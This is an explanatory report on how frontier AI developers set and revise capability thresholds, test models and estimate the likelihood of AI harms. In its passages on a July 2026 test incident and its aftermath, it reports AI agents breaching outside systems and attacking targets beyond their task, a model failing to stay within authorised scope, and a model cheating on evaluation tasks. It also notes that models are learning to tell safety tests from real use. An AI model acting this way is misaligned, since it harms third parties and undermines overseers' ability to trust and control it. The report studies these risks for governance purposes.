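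Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they probably helped to double the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computation and also get three times as much from each unit of it. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two such years give

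9 × 9 = 81

so a year at double pace brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling what each researcher produces.

That was one of four updates in the five months after version 3.0. Another, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, as Collingridge would have wanted. It also means that outsiders have to check which version was in force at the time to know whether a model crossed a threshold.

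### How often to test

A threshold helps only if somebody notices when a model reaches it. Suppose a measure of ability doubles every four months. Between two tests it grows by a factor of

2^(months between tests ÷ 4)

With a six-month gap, that is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. With a three-month gap it is 2^0.75, or about 1.7 times.

The developer therefore has to act well before the threshold, like the town with the sea wall. Suppose the measure is the length of task that a model can complete, and the developer wants strong safeguards in place before it reaches eight hours. A developer that tests every six months has to start work once a test shows

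8 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.8 hours

while one that tests every three months can wait for about 4.8 hours. If the safeguards take another two months to build, the figures fall to 2 hours and 3.4 hours. The sea rises by a fixed amount each year, but this measure multiplies, so each month of delay costs more than the one before.

According to Anthropic's history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed tests of lower quality. If the measure doubles every four months, it grows by only about 2% in three days, so the missed deadline hardly mattered. The longer interval allows much more growth, but Anthropic's reason for it is reasonable, because a hurried test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has committed to publishing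 a report on its models' risks every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI runs its tests mainly in response to events, so a new product doesn't go untested until the next scheduled date. It tests every leading model it plans to release, any AI agent that considerably extends what its systems can do, and existing models after significant changes, such as letting customers retrain them. But abilities can also grow without a release, as people find better ways to use existing models, so OpenAI treats a test result as a "lower bound" on what a model may be able to do.

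None of these growth factors is a growth in risk. A model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long doesn't become 2.8 times as dangerous. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model's chance of success at each rises from 50% to 90%. Its chance of completing the attack goes from

0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%

to

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

which is more than 350 times higher, although its success at each step hasn't even doubled. If one step needs laboratory skill that the model can't supply, the chance may not change at all. Better safeguards could cut the risk while ability grows, and defenders can use the same model to repair flaws before attackers find them. The interval between tests should therefore depend on how close a model is to an ability that matters, and a doubling time can't show that.

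### A breach during testing

In July 2026, during a test of cyber ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the model responsible was unreleased. Anthropic then reported evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

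The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it happened at a stage the framework covered in less detail. Most of the duties for a High model must be met before release, and this model had not reached that point. The test meant to measure the hazard caused the damage, with no malicious customer involved.

Tests of dangerous abilities are especially likely to go wrong in this way because good tests remove some of the protection that customers' versions have. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. OpenAI ran more tests after the breach and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

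Long-range autonomy, the ability that comes closest to explaining the incident, was in a research category. OpenAI had defined it as carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI left it out of the tracked categories because its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature. The framework still required a report on safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour if the model had this autonomy and reached the High level in any tracked category. A tracked category with its own thresholds might have drawn more attention to the danger, though we can't know whether it would have prevented the breach.

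### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

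Because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work with it that didn't meet the new requirements, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. In practice, OpenAI was treating "cannot rule out" as a category between High and Critical, with its own duties.

OpenAI had already acted under uncertainty in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. In *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg report from December, Coulton (2025) described the company as planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High cyber risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated that way. Under its framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision.

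Anthropic had been in a similar position that February, when it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy didn't strictly require one.

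Treating doubt this way moves the burden of proof, as the Wingspread declaration proposed. Normally a model stays below a threshold until somebody shows that it is above. Under "cannot rule out", the stricter treatment begins unless the developer can show that the model is below. The case for doing so depends on the stakes. Suppose a pause of several weeks costs $500 million and would prevent a harm of $200 billion. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above

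0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.25%

and few people would claim to know that the chance was lower than that for a model near the Critical level.

Once models get top marks on a test, it can no longer show which of them are below the capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on one public test of cyber ability. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a test from more recently discovered flaws and had experts try the model on well-protected software. Without new tests like these, a company would have to treat every later model as possibly Critical, which might be safe but would no longer help anyone decide which model to worry about first.

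OpenAI resolved the doubt within a month, declaring on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release and said it would make the model available soon, but would at first limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's top level, Critical, works more like the middle region of HSE's scheme than the top one. In the middle region, an activity may continue if its operator reduces the risk enough. Similarly, under its framework, OpenAI must halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. In this case, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

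OpenAI gave some evidence for its decision. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection to stop the attempts that get through. In a test modelled on the July breach, the older model, without its usual safeguards, went after targets outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI itself judged whether these large improvements were enough to make its product's risk tolerable.

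### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework because models such as Astra needed a broader approach. OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds when it classified Astra two weeks later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework for the new practices as work in progress, so Astra evidently arrived before the rules that OpenAI had expected to have ready for it.

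eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the announcement as an admission that the rulebook was out of date. OpenAI maintained that it was not reacting only to the Hugging Face breach. It was also tightening its standards generally as models approached thresholds that, in many cases, it had first drawn up in 2023.

There was also a dispute about who was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* described the closure of OpenAI's preparedness team in July, but that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the company reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risk in the same month as the breach. The facts are disputed, so it would be unfair to conclude much from this.

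OpenAI plans to change both when it assesses a model and what it looks for. Under the 2025 framework, it mainly assessed what a model could do at the time of release. It now wants stronger evidence during training that a model will do what people intend, a property researchers call *alignment*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before its public release.

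Astra's successor shows why alignment needs attention separately from capability. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far, so good behaviour evidently doesn't always carry over from one version to the next. These tests concerned what the model does without being asked, whereas the capability thresholds used to classify Astra describe what a model can do on request.

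### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic originally went further than its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors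 are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it said, those others would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do research on the best models or influence anyone. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

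Imaginary figures help to show what the argument needs. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 5% chance, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 5.95%

If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to 5%, so pausing looks safer. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if its presence at the frontier lowers the careless developer's risk by at least about one percentage point, for example through safety methods that others copy. There is some evidence of such influence. The blogger thezvi, though critical of the change, credits Anthropic's policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and thinks California and New York then put the idea into law. But the company's presence can also push others to move faster, which would weaken its conclusion.

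In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements between laboratories and governments harder to reach. He credits the company with announcing the change openly rather than first breaking the pledge in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. Both can be right, because withdrawing a bad promise may be worthwhile even though people will reasonably trust the next one less.

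Anthropic publishes the goals that replaced the pledge and reports its own progress on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one almost three months early by building a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. The company describes the goals as ambitious rather than binding, so missing one would embarrass it but wouldn't require it to stop anything.

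A clarification in April stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought best. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the pause in an essay calling for laws to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to all AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

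The pauses at both companies are evidence that a developer can slow down, at least for a while, without waiting for its rivals. But they don't replace Anthropic's old pledge, which let outsiders know beforehand what would make the company stop. Now Anthropic decides when to pause and when it has done enough to resume. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the pace of research in January, which may restore some of that predictability. Until then, a pause in releases protects customers and the people customers might harm, but it does little to prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the one in July.

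## How well can the likelihood of AI harms be estimated?

OpenAI could class Astra as Critical without saying how likely the model was to hurt anyone. Capability thresholds exist so that developers can act without an estimate of that likelihood. But anyone who decides that a safeguard is good enough, or sets a limit like HSE's, needs at least a rough one. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to estimate the likelihood, mostly using a method from engineering.

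### A method for accidents too rare to count

*Probabilistic risk assessment* splits a rare accident into events that are common enough to study. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails once in ten years, the backup then fails to start one time in 100, and the operators then fail to fix the problem one time in 20. The yearly chance of damage to the core by this route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005

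or 1 in 20,000, and nobody has to have seen a meltdown to calculate it. Each figure has to assume that the earlier failures have already happened. If a flood can knock out the pump and the backup together, the backup will fail much more often than one time in 100 when it matters.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the likelihood of harm is harder to estimate for AI than for a system such as a power grid. Engineers can draw a grid as a set of generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like that, and a model may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and her co-authors compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

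The method starts from a list of what the model can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has. Assessors trace each item forward to the harm it could cause in society, and also work backward from possible harms. They choose one band for likelihood, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and another for severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Bands this wide reflect the uncertainty better than a figure like 0.03%, but they feed into a large risk matrix. As in other risk matrices, two nearly equal risks can get different ratings if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

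### From a capability to a loss

Before estimating a probability, people need to define the outcome it applies to. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the route from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a disease, and the consequence is mass illness and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them. Chin gives no probabilities, but such a map is still useful because it shows where someone could interrupt the process.

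Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go on to the numbers. They work at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, and their basic formula for deliberate misuse is

expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of the individual steps, as it is for the reactor. The example below uses invented figures for an attack that locks a company's files and demands a ransom.

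| Link in the chain | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Groups that try | 10 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% |
| Chance of then reaching the important machines | 20% |
| Chance of then locking the files before anyone notices | 5% |
| Damage per success | $200 million |

The groups make 20 attempts a year. Each has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of success, so there are

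20 × 0.005 = 0.1 successes a year

or one every ten years on average, with an expected loss of $20 million a year.

AI could change any of these figures. It might bring in new groups, let each group try more often, or help with the step where most attempts now fail. SaferAI's researchers therefore estimate the chain twice, once assuming attackers have no useful AI and once assuming they do. The difference between the two results is the risk that AI adds, which they call *uplift*.

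Errors multiply along the chain too. If four factors could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3^4 = 81, but only if all four errors are in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the result will usually be within a factor of about nine. But an expert who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it at every step, in which case little of the error cancels.

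### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. They took the figures for attacks without AI from records of past attacks and had specialists check them. There were no such records for attacks with AI, so they asked experts what each factor would be if a model could solve certain test problems. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement for reactors, though nuclear experts have decades of operating records to consult.

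Collecting the estimates was slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Because each run used only one expert, the answers of someone who was optimistic in general were combined with each other and not with other experts' answers.

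For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the imaginary experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, in some cases by 70%. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human figures as with the AI model's.

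AI at its late-2025 level raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The imaginary experts explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the method, because the experts gave narrower ranges than those used for the estimates without AI, and cutting off the top of a range with a long upper tail lowers its average.

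SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. The models overstate risk by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do nothing new, but they also understate it by leaving out attacks that nobody has thought of. All nine models begin with a human attacker, so they would not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without one.

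The experts had tied many of their estimates to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems that soon left little room to measure further progress. The best model in the study could solve 55% of the problems, but by the following July the top score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### What a test result can support

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check at any company. For cyberattacks, they used a test in which a model has to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, which gives an estimated success rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, and in three in an earlier evaluation.

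Failure in every run is also weak evidence, because a few runs can miss a rare success, just as a small drug trial can miss a rare side effect. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of several older models as below 5% because those models never finished the attack in ten or 15 runs. But ten failures in ten runs rule out only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take about 60 runs, all of them failures.

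They then put the test result into a chain like SaferAI's, using illustrative figures of their own. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.) To keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what an openly sold version would give them. If the added harm is proportional to the starting estimate, that figure becomes about 7.5% for $100 billion and 0.75% for $1 trillion. They admit that the $1 billion limit is a loose comparison, because it comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident and not a yearly total.

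Sensibly, their proposed threshold doesn't depend on this calculation. It applies as soon as a model completes the whole attack once in a fixed number of runs, regardless of any estimate of what cybercrime costs.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had a different problem when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The model had cheated on some tasks, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

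| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

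METR normally counts cheating as failure. That must be right for an employer who wants the work done properly, but it is less obviously right for estimating danger, because a model that gets around a task's rules may have shown the very ability that worries a security team.

### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, evidence has been missing on whether a model that answers questions well can also help a beginner do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' usual safety filters off.

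The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no teacher and no written protocols. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

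Other results slightly favoured AI. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and at nearly every step that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group got that far. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners needed to see how someone holds the equipment.

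The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the AI models it tested, such as a tenfold increase, but weak evidence about smaller effects. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models were older than those available now.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into risk estimates using past cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events. It estimates what would follow if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. In the trial, a ratio of 2.62 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of almost 11 points. The trial involved easier tasks and a simpler virus, so the two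 increases aren't really comparable. Still, the largest trial of its kind couldn't rule out an effect as large as the one the study treats as alarming. Anterola and colleagues also examined the biological evidence and concluded that it was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### An answer on both sides of the limit

Suppose a regulator wants to use the trial anyway. The following inputs are again invented. Without AI, people make 20 attempts a year to carry out some attack, and each has a 0.5% chance of success, which gives 0.1 successes a year. The regulator has decided that anything above 0.1 is intolerable. With no better figure available, it uses the trial's interval for a typical task as a stand-in for the effect of AI on the chance of success:

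0.1 × 0.74 = 0.074

0.1 × 2.62 = 0.262

The limit lies between the two figures. The chance of at least one success in ten years is about 52% at the lower figure and about 93% at the higher one. The central estimate of 1.42 gives 0.142, which is above the limit. A regulator could ban the model on that basis, but the same evidence is consistent with the model making the attack less likely.

The stand-in is also questionable because AI's effect on one task isn't the same as its effect on a whole attack. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three steps, it would multiply the overall success rate by 1.42^3, or about 2.9. But Hong and colleagues' statistical estimate for the three core tasks together is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI. Using that interval, the range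 is 0.069 to 0.235, which still includes the limit.

A larger trial would narrow this range, but it would not settle whether the risk is tolerable, because the estimate also depends on the number of attempts per year, which no laboratory trial can measure. If there are ten attempts a year instead of 20, the original range becomes 0.037 to 0.131, and most of it then falls on the tolerable side.

### What forecasters expect

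Another approach is to skip the chain and ask people for the final figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and 35% among the general public.

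The experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance that it happens by then. Both answers fit a steady chance of roughly 4% a year, so the experts seem to treat such an event more like a regular hazard than a sudden turning point.

The experts were much less sure about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast AI will improve, which experts also disagree about. These medians also don't show how far apart individuals are. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%.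 Months of discussion hardly changed either figure.

Surveys can also cover a narrower question. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed experts about programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI that could build such worms was widely available. The group was small, and its members disagreed about which safeguards would help.

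The laboratory trial is a rare case in which forecasts can be checked against a result. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. They were clearly wrong about how hard the work was, but they may not have been wrong about the effect of AI, because the ratio they expected between the AI and internet groups' completion rates, 2.25, is within the trial's interval.

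### Are rough numbers better than none?

People who build these models argue that a number exposes assumptions that a word such as "remote" would hide. If one expert says that AI triples the risk of an attack and another says it multiplies the risk by only 1.2, they can find the step where they disagree. Murray and colleagues add that a wrong number can be caught, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, someone has to explain why. Numbers also allow comparison with other industries. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no AI developer can say how its products compare.

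The critics' first complaint is that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement. For example, after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers had no evidence for their figure, but it had helped them to keep launching. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

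Others hold that AI outcomes are uncertain in Knight's sense, meaning that there is no group of similar cases from which to estimate a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in 2024 about the risk of human extinction from AI. They added that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is good at predicting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster, and the second a 99% chance. After ten such years, there is almost no reason to prefer either forecaster, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

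This is a strong objection to figures for extinction, but a weaker one to figures for ransomware, which happens every week and leaves records. Ransomware is still hard to estimate because attackers and defenders react to each other. If an attack becomes profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on security. A chain with fixed numbers of attackers and fixed defences doesn't capture this.

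A company that declines to put a number on the risk still makes a judgement about it when it releases a model, because it is acting as if the risk were low enough.

The history of nuclear power suggests that such models can be better at identifying how accidents might happen than at estimating how likely they are. In 1975 the first full assessment of American reactors put the yearly chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor. Three years later a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. That March, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. With about 60 American reactors running, the study's estimate had implied roughly a 1% chance of a core melting so soon. But the study had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes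 as more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the accident came from a stuck valve and confused operators.

The study's total was doubtful, but its comparison of the steps was valuable. The same is probably true for AI. If a safeguard stops half the attempts that would have succeeded, it halves the number of successes whether there are ten attempts a year or 10,000, so a developer can compare safeguards without knowing the total. But whether the total exceeds a legal limit depends on every figure in the chain, and for AI several of them are guesses.

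### Waiting for better evidence

More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by independent experts. It calls the policymaker's problem an *evidence dilemma*. If governments act early on thin evidence, they may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may happen first. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the main obstacle is now the speed of the technology. Fattahi (2026) summarises the latest edition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and highlights that models are also learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence.

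The laboratory trial illustrates the dilemma. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. The trial took almost eight months from the first session to publication, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the participants had finished. A trial large enough to give a clear answer would probably cover models that few people still used by the time the results were published.

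Officials can't remove this delay, but they can decide in advance how to treat a wide interval. One rule would be to act whenever the upper end is intolerable, much as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In the invented example, that means acting at 0.262. The rule would produce false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, because better evidence would be the only way to lower the upper end. A rule that waits for a statistically significant increase has the opposite effect, because smaller trials are less likely to find one. A developer that would rather not know could run a small trial.

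## Which AI harms do risk categories leave out?

A larger trial can improve an estimate only for a harm that somebody has already chosen to measure. Suppose an employer secretly uses AI to read its employees' private messages and never acts on what it finds. Nobody loses a job or any money. The intrusion is certain but the measurable damage is zero, so the expected loss is

1 × $0 = $0

Most people would say that an employer that spied on its staff had wronged them. An assessor could put a price on the lost privacy, but paying it wouldn't give the employer the right to spy.

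### Wrongs that don't depend on the odds

Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that choosing to treat the harms of AI as risks has consequences. Unlike a danger, which people try to avoid, a risk is something they accept in return for a benefit. Legislators who speak of risk have therefore usually assumed that somebody will use the technology, and they look for ways to improve it. If a tool that judges job applicants by their faces is less accurate for women, they will want the company to retrain it, but they are less likely to ask whether employers should use such a tool at all.

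Risk assessment also adds up harms and benefits across a population, so a large benefit to many people can outweigh a severe harm to a few. Kaminski adds that the "average" person in these calculations has typically been an adult white man, which makes it easy to miss harm to anyone else.

The kind of risk regulation partly determines how serious these problems are. Kaminski distinguishes four models, which the table applies to software that scores job applicants.

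| Model | Origin | What would happen to the scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | American agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Officials estimate how many good applicants it rejects and weigh that against its benefits |
| Democratic oversight | US National Environmental Policy Act | Officials publish an assessment and hear from the public before they decide |
| Risk-based enforcement | Britain | Inspectors visit the sellers that pose the most risk |
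| Enterprise risk management | Standards from bodies such as NIST, an American agency | The seller manages its own risks, often under a voluntary standard |

Only democratic oversight gives applicants a say before employers start using the software.

Kaminski criticises risk regulation as legislators usually practise it. She accepts that risk regulation in a broader sense can start with a ban, since American law keeps new medicines and nuclear reactors out of use until an agency judges them safe enough. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring without requiring a calculation of its risk. But someone must first decide that a practice is unacceptable, and Kusche argues, in discussing fundamental rights, that the Act gives no method for such judgements.

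Probability still matters for most rights. European human rights law never permits torture, but it lets governments limit privacy for a good enough reason, and whether a reason is good enough depends partly on how often the system intrudes on people. An authority that can stop either ten violations or a thousand similar ones should stop the thousand first. So the idea that some acts are wrong whatever their probability justifies a short list of bans but helps little with everything else.

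Kaminski would make more use of other legal tools, including liability, which can compensate the person harmed. But courts also struggle with harms that are hard to measure. The credit agency TransUnion used software that marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers if their names resembled names on a government list. In 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. It did not allow another 6,332 to claim damages, though they had the same kind of alert in their files, because a risk of future harm wasn't enough. Kaminski recognises this difficulty in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, where she writes that risk regulation seems a good fit in many ways because AI harms often affect many people, are hard to trace to a cause and may not have happened yet.

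### Damage without an incident

Some harm builds up so slowly that nobody can say when it happened. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the technology and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. But if the doctors were losing skill, no single examination would count as an incident, and a test of the AI alone would still show that it worked.

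Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so his definition excludes the accumulative route.

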